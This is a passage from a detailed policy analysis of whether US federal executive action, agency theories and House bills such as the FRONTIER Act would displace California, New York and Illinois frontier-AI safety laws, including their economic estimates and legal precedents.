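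A sound estimate would compare AI's growth with and without the state laws. Wagener never estimates growth with the laws in place, so his figure depends on assuming that preemption is responsible for all of AI's gain. If it were responsible for a tenth, his method would give $56 billion in extra revenue over ten years, and for a hundredth, less than $6 billion. He offers no data on the actual share.

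There is an independent estimate of AI's effect on the budget, but not of preemption's. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives a "very preliminary" estimate that AI as a whole will lower deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. Deficits and tax revenue are different measures, but it would be strange if a policy that only speeds up AI adoption brought in more money than AI itself. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Penn Wharton expects growth to be strongest in the early 2030s rather than evenly spread.

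A Yale team estimates that slow AI growth would barely change federal revenue in 2030, while rapid growth would add $216 billion, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Wagener's figure for 2030 is $47 billion. The Yale scenarios vary the growth that AI produces but not the law.

The other $39 billion would come from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over a decade. He assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, and he multiplies the two to get a 3% saving. He gives no evidence for the 20%. The multiplication is also correct only if the 20% means 20 more users in every 100 workers. If 40 in 100 workers already use AI and that number rises by 20%, there are only 8 more users, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. The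 estimate also requires contractors to pass the whole saving on to the government.

Wagener's earlier paper for CCIA, *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), gave a much lower estimate of the benefit, up to $269 billion. In November he cut the contract savings from $65 billion to $39 billion but raised the tax revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion. The increase came from how he added up the gains, not from new evidence about state laws. In May he counted the same $120 billion of extra GDP every year. In November he used a lower growth forecast but let the gains build up, from $47 billion in 2026 to about $660 billion in 2035.

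Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, gives a smaller estimate, a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. It extends Colorado's AI Act to the whole country and relies on a projection that the act would cut the state's productivity by 1%. That law concerns discrimination by automated systems, so the estimate doesn't measure the cost of requiring safety plans or incident reports.

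None of these estimates includes the cost of complying with a frontier-model law. The slowdown Wagener describes also doesn't apply well to those laws, because a law firm in Albany that adopts a chatbot has no duties under the RAISE Act, and no state can hold up the release of a new model by withholding approval. The frontier laws could still cost developers staff time and audit fees, but that cost is much smaller than the cost of a slower rollout of AI across the economy.

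### What the 1,134 bills contain

Wagener also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using National Conference of State Legislatures data last updated on July 10, 2025. None of the 131 is a frontier-model law, because California enacted the first one, SB 53, that September.

Wagener sorts the bills by state, not by subject. Adler (2025), in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*, reviewed the bills behind a similar total and found that roughly 40% were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for AI developers. Applied to Wagener's total, those shares leave about 68 bills that do set such requirements. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 bills a year mattered to frontier development, and he expected the vast majority of those to fail.

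Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote to rebut the headline number, and his figure of 40 is a judgment rather than a count. But Dean Ball, a former Trump White House technology official, largely agrees with him. Ball has said that only a few dozen of the bills are substantive regulation, according to Consumer Federation of America (2025). He also wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* that the figure of 1,000 bills "deserves some nuance."

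The remaining bills cover many subjects. A list on the Senate Commerce Committee website includes Colorado's discrimination law, a Utah law requiring businesses to disclose their use of AI, and bans on rent-setting algorithms. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving cars. Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counted 276 enacted bills, partly because it included state budgets that fund AI research. These lists overlap and use different definitions, so they don't provide a reliable count of laws on deepfakes, chatbots or government use of AI.

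Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that legislators in 44 states and the District of Columbia had introduced more than 800 AI bills by March 20, 2026. But only three states had frontier-model laws by December.

### Can a developer just follow the strictest state?

Adler asked critics to name actual contradictions between state laws instead of citing the number of bills. Schruers named one at the December panel. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. This is a problem for social media companies, but it does not involve the frontier-model laws.

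Under those laws, a developer can mostly comply everywhere by following the strictest state's rule on each point. It can write its framework in the detail New York requires, hire the auditor Illinois requires, and report every incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred. This works because the laws differ in how much they demand, and none forbids what another requires.

The approach leaves duplicate registrations, fees and penalties in place. One broken promise in a framework could bring a fine in each of the three states, and the attorneys general might interpret the same words differently.

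Future laws could cause worse problems. If one state required companies to choose an auditor from the state's approved list, a developer might need two audits. If one state required companies to publish test results and another banned their publication for security reasons, no developer could obey both. No state has yet created either problem in a frontier-model law, but both would be good reasons for a federal rule.

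### Small firms

Schruers argued that inconsistent rules would burden smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states. The reasoning is sound, since a 20-person company needs much the same legal advice as a 2,000-person one. It applies to laws such as Colorado's AI Act, which as passed covered businesses that develop or use high-risk systems.

The frontier-model laws mostly exempt small firms through their computing and revenue thresholds, but the computing threshold may become outdated. Critics of California's vetoed 2024 bill warned that a fixed computing threshold could eventually cover routine development, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). As computing gets cheaper, more small firms will exceed it and have to publish transparency reports. A federal law with the same threshold would also have this problem.

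### Do states learn from each other, or does one state decide for all?

Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" that can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. The history of the frontier-model laws fits his argument, since New York and Illinois both borrowed California's design. Only Illinois added audits, so it should produce the first evidence on whether yearly audits catch broken promises. Fiefia said Utah lawmakers are considering whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Schruers replied that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure.

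Critics answer that these experiments affect people outside the state that runs them. Wagener notes that legal risk in one state can spread nationwide if companies cannot avoid doing business there. Thierer's testimony to the House Judiciary Committee cited an essay by Kevin Frazier on the limits of states as laboratories when their AI policies reach beyond their borders. A developer usually releases the same model nationwide and publishes one framework for it. California's rules therefore affect people in Texas, who cannot vote in California, and no unaffected state is left for comparing results.

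How much one state's rule affects people in other states depends on what it requires. If California requires a developer to publish a safety plan, Texans can read it too and lose little. But a rule about how a model must be built could let one legislature change the product for the whole country. California's vetoed 2024 bill included a shutdown requirement that raised concerns about its effect on open-source development. A kill-switch requirement in New York would raise the same concerns.

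Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Congress would then be responsible for the main subject of the state frontier-model laws, including his own proposal for Utah. But neither he nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. If Congress or the courts removed the state laws before such a law passed, developers would have no equivalent federal duty to publish safety plans or report incidents.

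## Can the president or a federal agency override state AI laws without Congress?

On December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directs federal officials to challenge those laws in court, list the ones they consider worst, withhold money from states that have them, and look for existing federal powers that could override them. By early December 2026, the order had not removed any duty from the California, New York or Illinois frontier-model laws. Some of its instructions never had the legal power to do so, and others can do so only if a court agrees or a state backs down.

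### What the order tells officials to do

In his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objects that 50 sets of state rules burden startups, that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate beyond their own borders. The only law he names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (automated decisions that disadvantage protected groups), which he claims may force models to give false results. He does not mention California's SB 53, although Governor Newsom had signed it ten weeks earlier.

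| Instruction | Deadline | What it would take to change a state duty |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general creates a task force to sue over state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | A court rules against the law, or the state gives way |
| The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Another agency, a court or the state acts on the list |
| Commerce makes listed states ineligible for leftover broadband funds | March 11, 2026 | The state repeals or suspends its law to keep the money |
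| Other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants | None | The state agrees not to enforce its law |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) starts a proceeding on a federal AI disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | The FCC adopts a rule that survives in court |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues a policy statement on deception | March 11, 2026 | A court accepts the FTC's theory |
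| White House advisers draft a preemption bill | None | Congress passes it |

Much of the order depends on the Commerce list. The list determines which states lose broadband money and starts the FCC's 90-day clock, and Commerce can use it to refer laws to the task force. Commerce must list any law that makes models alter truthful outputs, and any law that may make developers "disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. The frontier-model laws could fall into the disclosure category. But the list would only be the Commerce secretary's opinion, and developers would still have to obey the laws on it.

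Broadband Breakfast's November 29, 2026 review of the federal campaign mentions neither a published Commerce list nor an FCC proceeding, though such a short article could easily have left them out. Even if they exist, neither a list nor an open proceeding displaces state law.

### Why an order alone does not displace state law

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal laws and treaties priority over state law. An executive order has the force of law only when the president is using a power that a statute or the Constitution gives him. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

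In a more recent case, *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not override Texas's rules on criminal appeals without Congress, even to carry out an international judgment based on a treaty. The International Court of Justice had decided that the United States broke the treaty by failing to tell arrested Mexican citizens that they could contact their consulate. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to the decision, and Texas refused.

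An executive order is more likely to override state law when it rests on a statute. In 1974, the Supreme Court held that an order on federal employees' unions could limit Virginia's libel law, because Congress had given the president authority over the federal workforce. Trump's AI order cites no comparable statute. In it, he also concedes that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, and he asks his advisers to draft the bill.

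The best argument for presidential power comes from foreign affairs. In 1999, California required insurers to disclose every policy that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could make claims. An insurer that refused could lose its license. Meanwhile, President Clinton was negotiating a compensation fund with Germany, and he promised to discourage separate action by the states. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down California's law by 5 votes to 4. Although no statute barred the law and the agreement with Germany did not expressly preempt it, the Court held that its clear conflict with the president's foreign policy was enough.

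California's insurance law was also a disclosure law, which strengthens the parallel. A government lawyer could argue that the United States is competing with China over frontier AI, that the president has chosen light regulation to win, and that a single state's disclosure mandate undermines that choice. The order's references to "adversaries" and "global AI dominance" would support this argument.

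The argument is still weak. In *Garamendi*, Clinton had made agreements with foreign governments, and presidents had been settling citizens' claims against other countries for about two centuries with Congress's acquiescence. *Medellín* later described the decision as being about that practice. Congress has not acquiesced on AI, since the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. Protecting residents from catastrophic accidents is also a much more traditional state job than settling wartime insurance claims. If competition with foreign countries were enough to preempt state law, a president could use it to override state taxes, wage laws or building codes. An actual treaty or executive agreement on AI safety reporting would make the argument much stronger.

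### What would the FCC need?

Federal regulations can displace state law just as statutes can, but only if a statute gives the agency that authority. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC wanted states to use its method for writing off old telephone equipment when they set local phone rates. The Supreme Court ruled for the states because Congress had left local service to them. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act," let alone preempt state law, until Congress confers that power.

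The FCC lost on similar grounds in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). It had repealed its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, and had barred states from adopting their own. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the repeal but threw out the blanket ban on state rules, because the FCC had decided it lacked authority to regulate broadband in that way and so could not stop the states from doing so. California's net neutrality law took effect, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block it.

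If the FCC ordered AI developers to report incidents within 30 days and claimed that its rule replaced New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have to show that the Communications Act lets it regulate companies that train AI models. The Act covers communication by wire and radio. A chatbot's answers travel over the internet, but so do newspaper articles, and the FCC does not regulate newspapers. One section of the Act lets the FCC preempt state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services, but a law requiring a safety plan does not prevent any company from offering them.

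Until 2024, the FCC could have argued that the Act was ambiguous and asked judges to accept its reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, called *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit applied *Loper Bright* to strike down the FCC's revived net neutrality rules. A court that takes the same approach is unlikely to let the FCC regulate AI developers.

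The FCC instruction is the part of the order that most directly targets the frontier-model laws, because those laws mainly impose reporting and disclosure duties. It also has the weakest legal basis.

### The FTC's theory that state law causes deception

The FTC has a stronger claim to jurisdiction because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses, including AI companies. On July 1, 2026, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, almost four months after Trump's deadline. In Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson says he expects the comments to help the commission write a final policy. Broadband Breakfast still called the statement "proposed" on November 29, so the FTC had apparently not adopted it by then.

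The FTC's argument runs as follows:

1. People generally use AI systems to get accurate predictions and recommendations, according to the law firm Steptoe's account of the proposal.
2. AI companies encourage this expectation. The FTC quotes their marketing to show that they promise the best answer that their technology and resources allow, according to another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit (2026).
3. A company that secretly steers its model away from the best answer therefore misleads its customers. This is deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decisions.
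4. A company's motive makes no difference. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), secret steering can be illegal even if the company did it to comply with a state law.
5. A state law that requires such steering requires what federal law forbids. In the FTC's words, it is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

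A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might adjust its model to comply with a state ban on discriminatory rankings. If employers believe they are getting the model's unadjusted prediction, the FTC could reasonably accuse the company of deceiving them. That accusation would apply ordinary consumer law in a new setting.

The preemption argument is harder to make because the FTC accepts that a company may be able to avoid deception, under certain conditions, by being truthful about what its model aims to do. The software company can satisfy both the state and the FTC by adjusting its rankings and telling employers that it does so. It would be unable to comply with both only if the state required the adjustment and also banned the company from disclosing it.

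The FTC could still argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5, but states have banned deceptive business practices for decades, and courts have generally treated those bans as compatible with the FTC Act. A policy statement also carries little weight as a source of federal law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its drug-labeling rules preempted state lawsuits, even while *Chevron* was still good law. A formal FTC rule against secret steering could displace a state law that conflicted with it, but the FTC would need to show that the practice was widespread, hold hearings and defend the rule in court.

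Colorado's "recently revised" act is also a weak example for the FTC, which named it as a law that might tempt companies into deceptive steering. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the center of the dispute. The replacement, signed on May 14, relies on notices, so it pushes companies toward the disclosure that the FTC accepts as a cure.

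Steptoe thinks the proposal's preemption theory could substantially affect state AI laws. Tech Policy Press (2026) argues that the proposal makes no meaningful case for preemption and is mainly an aggressive theory of how the FTC can regulate AI companies. Tech Policy Press has the better reading of the law, but Steptoe may be closer to how a company's lawyers will react, since a federal investigation is expensive even when the theory behind it is poor. However, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It has to obtain an order and then show that the company broke it.

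EPIC (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. It argues that complying with a consumer-protection law is not deceptive, that the FTC failed to show otherwise, and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. The authority argument is stronger. A company can comply with a state law and still mislead its customers about how it did so, but that justifies FTC action only against the misleading claims, not the state law.

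In a joint comment, the digital rights group EFF (2026) reaches the same conclusion about preemption and adds a First Amendment objection. It argues that the FTC would become a government judge of viewpoints if it decided which AI answers are accurate enough. EFF also worries that the statement is vague enough for officials to use it to pressure AI companies informally.

### Does the theory reach the frontier-model laws?

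The FTC's theory applies to laws that require companies to change truthful outputs. The publication and reporting duties in the frontier-model laws do not govern how a model answers questions. The laws' ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has the same purpose as Section 5.

The duty to follow a published framework comes closest to creating a conflict. If a developer promises that its model will refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, state law requires the developer to keep that promise, which changes the model's answers. But a refusal does not mislead users, who can see that the model has refused, and the developer chose the safeguard and told the public about it.

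A harder case is a safeguard that deceives the user. Suppose a developer trains its model to give subtly wrong instructions to anyone who seems to be building a weapon, and removes this detail from its published framework for security reasons. The developer would be secretly steering outputs, and state law would require it to follow its framework. The FTC would still have a weak case for preemption, because the state never required that particular safeguard and the developer could amend its framework to use open refusals instead. According to Spencer Fane (2026), the FTC's proposal also leaves room for some safety measures. The agency does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, and it does not treat honest technical errors as deceptive by themselves.

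Opponents of the frontier-model laws would therefore do better to argue that the laws compel speech. Trump's order raises that objection separately, in its instructions for the Commerce list.

### Can the government withhold broadband money?

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The Trump administration cut the cost of the planned networks, which left some of each state's allocation unspent. Broadband Breakfast describes the order as making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this leftover money, which the order calls "non-deployment funds." The cutoff would come from a notice that the order tells the Commerce Department to issue, and would apply "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

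The Supreme Court set the main limits on conditions attached to federal funding for states in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5% of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Court upheld the condition. Under *Dole*, federal spending must serve the general welfare, the condition must be clear to states when they accept the money, and it must relate to the purpose of the program and not require anything unconstitutional. The financial pressure must also not amount to compulsion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found that Congress had unconstitutionally coerced states by threatening them with the loss of all their Medicaid money, more than 10% of a typical state's budget, if they refused to expand the program.

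The BEAD condition probably doesn't compel states to comply. In 2023 the program allocated about $1.86 billion to California, $1.04 billion to Illinois and $665 million to New York. California's whole allocation is less than 1% of what the state spends in one year, and the order affects only the leftover funds.

Courts have been lenient about the requirement that the condition be related to the program, which helps the government. The order tries to show a connection by requiring Commerce to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband construction and the applications that use fast networks. That explanation looks strained for a law about bioweapon risk assessments, but courts might accept it.

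The lack of clear notice is a serious problem. The 2021 statute has no condition about AI laws, and Commerce had allocated the money to states two years before Trump signed the order. States could argue that the government changed the terms after they had accepted them.

Commerce's authority to set such a condition is an even bigger problem. *Dole* concerned a condition that Congress wrote, and the Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending. During Trump's first term, the Ninth Circuit ruled that he could not withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorized that condition. Commerce would have to find its authority in the broadband statute, which gives it discretion over how states use their BEAD money. Reading that discretion as a power over states' unrelated laws would be a stretch. The Senate had also voted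 to remove the 2025 moratorium after its supporters rewrote it as a condition on new broadband money.

The order also tells other agencies to consider conditions on their discretionary grants. A state with a targeted law could keep its eligibility by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it receives the money. Such an agreement is one of the few ways the order could suspend a state duty without a court or Congress. It would be awkward in practice because a governor who signs one may not control enforcement. New York's attorney general, for example, would bring most cases under the RAISE Act and is elected separately from the governor.

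### The letter to Utah

The White House can also try to persuade state lawmakers, which requires no legal authority. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of frontier models to publish plans for managing public safety risks and protecting children. In February 2026, the White House sent Utah lawmakers a letter opposing the bill and calling it unfixable. The bill failed.

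The letter had no legal force, and its effect is hard to separate from the ordinary reasons that bills fail. But it shows the administration opposes more than just laws that change what models output, because HB 286 was mainly a transparency bill. Trump's order told his advisers to leave child safety, among other subjects, to the states when they drafted a preemption bill.

The same kind of pressure did not stop New York or Illinois. Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act six weeks after the letter to Utah, and Governor Pritzker signed the stricter Illinois law that July. Both governors are Democrats and Utah's legislature is Republican, so a letter from a Republican White House probably has the most influence where Republicans control the legislature, though three states are too few to prove it.

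### The task force and its successor

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, one day before the deadline. Her memorandum, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives the task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with the president's policy. Bondi or her designee would lead it, the associate attorney general would be vice chair, and its members would come from the Civil Division and the solicitor general's office, among others.

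The task force could argue that state laws burden interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are unlawful for some other reason. The Justice Department could already have made these arguments. The order and the memorandum assigned staff to the work and made it a priority, but judges will apply the same law as before.

xAI and then the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI Act in court, and Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on either challenge. This is the clearest example of a state changing its legal requirements during the federal campaign. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements." But Colorado's own legislature made the change, and it had already postponed the original act once under pressure from businesses.

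Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, folded the task force into a larger one in a memorandum dated October 13, 2026, which the Justice Department announced on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the new task force's six jobs. Most concern criminal and civil enforcement against people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, criminal organizations and fraudsters. Another is to incorporate the January task force's work and coordinate the civil lawsuits the department brings over AI. The new task force will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation."

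The Justice Department therefore no longer has a group devoted solely to challenging state laws, but the threat to states may remain. The new group took over the old one's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its members include the FBI, the Criminal Division, and two offices that can litigate against states: the Civil Division and the solicitor general's office.

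*Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), released on December 3, announces the task force's first published guidance, which gives criteria that prosecutors will use to judge the compliance programs of firms that develop or use AI. The announcement does not mention state AI laws. Stephen Weiss, a co-chair of the task force, urged companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor them in real time and "welcome independent testing." A developer that followed his advice would be doing much of what the state laws require it to document.

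The new name comes from Executive Order 14434, signed by Trump on September 29, 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence." ExecutiveGov credits the order with creating the Super Intelligence Force, a separate White House group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. But the order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, doesn't create the group or mention state laws. Trump announced the Force on October 4, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

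The September order leaves earlier presidential actions unchanged, so Executive Order 14365 remains in force. The September order also gives Trump's science adviser until November 28 to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to enact. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) suggests that the proposal could include preemption, but that would again depend on Congress.

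The Force may matter more to developers than the renaming. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to recommend a role for the federal government, and its work includes reviewing how companies report AI breaches and other incidents. If a federal agency then published strict enough incident-reporting guidance, California and New York could accept it as a substitute under the equivalence clauses in their laws. The executive branch could thus change a developer's state duties without Congress, but only if the states agreed.

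## What would the bills in Congress remove, and what would they leave?

Congress, unlike the president, can end a state duty without the state's agreement. Between May 2025 and November 2026, its members and the White House proposed several ways to do this, and the proposals gradually covered less state law. None had become law by early December 2026. The current House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing certain duties on AI developers and would create federal duties that closely resemble them. Its effect on the California, New York and Illinois laws depends on the meaning of a few ordinary words, including "new."

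### From a ten-year moratorium to a federal floor

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The moratorium would have exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, but it would not have created any federal safety duties.

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, supporters looked for another bill that members would find hard to oppose. In November 2025, House majority leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were considering adding a ban to the annual defense bill, and Trump urged them to do it "or pass a separate Bill," according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections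 for Three Years* (2026). By March 2026, House Republican leaders and the White House hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

The White House's legislative framework, published on March 20, 2026, asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It also asked Congress to bar states from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI or penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States would keep generally applicable child-protection laws. A statute that followed these requests would end most of the frontier-model duties, since safety plans and risk assessments concern how companies develop models.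 Congress would still have to write the text.

Senator Blackburn, who had turned against the 2025 moratorium, wrote her own proposal. Its general preemption provision, section 1701, broadly preserves "generally applicable" law. That wording would do little to protect the frontier-model laws, which apply only to AI developers. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen did not expect the bill to affect state work on AI bias and automated decisions, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*.

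On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it combined preemption with federal duties. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but states could still have regulated its use or deployment (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

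The line between development and deployment was unclear. A state could have argued that its transparency-report requirement regulates deployment, because the report is required only when a developer releases a model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded only that the draft "could" preempt the three frontier-model laws. Trahan's office was more definite. It listed California's training-data law (AB 2013) and part of its watermarking law (SB 942) as preempted, and said the frontier-model laws would be "federalized." Roll Call pointed out that the draft made no distinction between federalizing and preempting a law.

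Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much state law (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. They also split up the draft, because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23.

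On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would turn its preemption clause into a federal floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, Broadband Breakfast reported. She had not released the full text by November 29.

### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) identifies three subjects:

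- **Risk transparency:** a developer's disclosure, to a state or anyone else, of how it manages catastrophic risks, what its tests for them found, or what a model can do where that bears on such risks.
- **Outside audits:** any assessment of a developer's work on catastrophic risk by someone other than the developer. This includes requirements to register or obtain a certificate before developing or releasing a model.
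- **Incident reporting:** a developer's reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

Under section 9(b), no state or local government may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on any of these subjects. The June draft had a three-year limit, but the July text has no expiry date. If Congress passed the July text, states would regain these powers only if Congress changed the law again.

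Section 9 would last longer than the June draft but covers far fewer laws. California's AB 2013 would survive because a summary of training data doesn't normally concern catastrophic risk, and the state's watermarking rules would survive too. Section 9(b) also would not stop New York from requiring a kill switch, since a shutdown mechanism is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A developer challenging that requirement would need to rely on conflict preemption, perhaps by arguing that the bill makes the Commerce Department responsible for deciding whether to halt a dangerous model. The July text would therefore prevent states from requiring a safety plan but leave them some room to dictate how companies build models.

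### The federal duties that would replace the state ones

The bill uses the states' threshold of 10^26 computing operations but divides developers into three groups by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

- Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also publish and follow a framework, register, and hire an independent auditor every year.
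- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also submit to continuing assessment by an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would report at least every six months.

These duties are stricter than the states' in several ways. The verification organization would judge whether a developer's plan is good enough, which the bill defines as having safeguards that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The states check only whether the developer follows its own plan. The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. A developer would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws do not require.

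Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The commerce secretary could also order a company to suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," a power that no state frontier-model law includes.

But some companies would have fewer duties than they do now. A developer with $700 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years is a large frontier developer under the state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be an ordinary frontier developer, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

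State attorneys general would keep a role. They could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal law, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's on hold. California would still lose some control, because its incident reports currently go to the Office of Emergency Services and the opt-in covers only its attorney general.

The table applies each proposal to the current duties in the three state laws. None of those laws existed when the Senate voted in July 2025, so the moratorium column shows how the proposal's wording would have affected them.

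| State duty | 2025 moratorium | White House framework, March 2026 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Suspended | Ends | Probably ends; federal framework instead | Ends unless "new" spares it; federal framework a year later | Stays if more protective |
| Report critical safety incidents | Suspended | Ends | Probably ends; federal report within 15 days | Ends unless "new" spares it; federal report within 72 hours | Stays if more protective |
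| Hire an independent auditor (Illinois) | Suspended | Ends | Probably ends; federal audits twice a year | Ends unless "new" spares it; federal audits a year later | Stays if more protective |
| Protect whistleblowers (California, Illinois) | Probably suspended | Unclear | Probably ends; federal protection instead | Probably stays; no federal protection | Probably stays |
| Duration of preemption | Ten years | For Congress to decide | Three years | Permanent | No text yet |

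The clearest difference between the June and July texts is whistleblower protection. The June draft included federal protection for employees, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* listed among the draft's main frontier provisions. The July bill has none. But its preemption clause covers disclosures and reports by a developer, and an employee who goes to the attorney general is not the developer. California's and Illinois's protections against retaliation should therefore survive.

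California protects employees who report violations of SB 53, but that protection would mean little if most of SB 53 were unenforceable. Employees would still be protected when reporting a specific and substantial danger. New York's law has no whistleblower clause, so workers there would get no whistleblower protection from either the state or the federal law.

### Does "new" spare the laws already in force?

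If "new" refers to time, California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their existing laws, and the bill would preempt only later requirements. If "new" means additional to the federal duties, the bill would preempt most of what the three states require.

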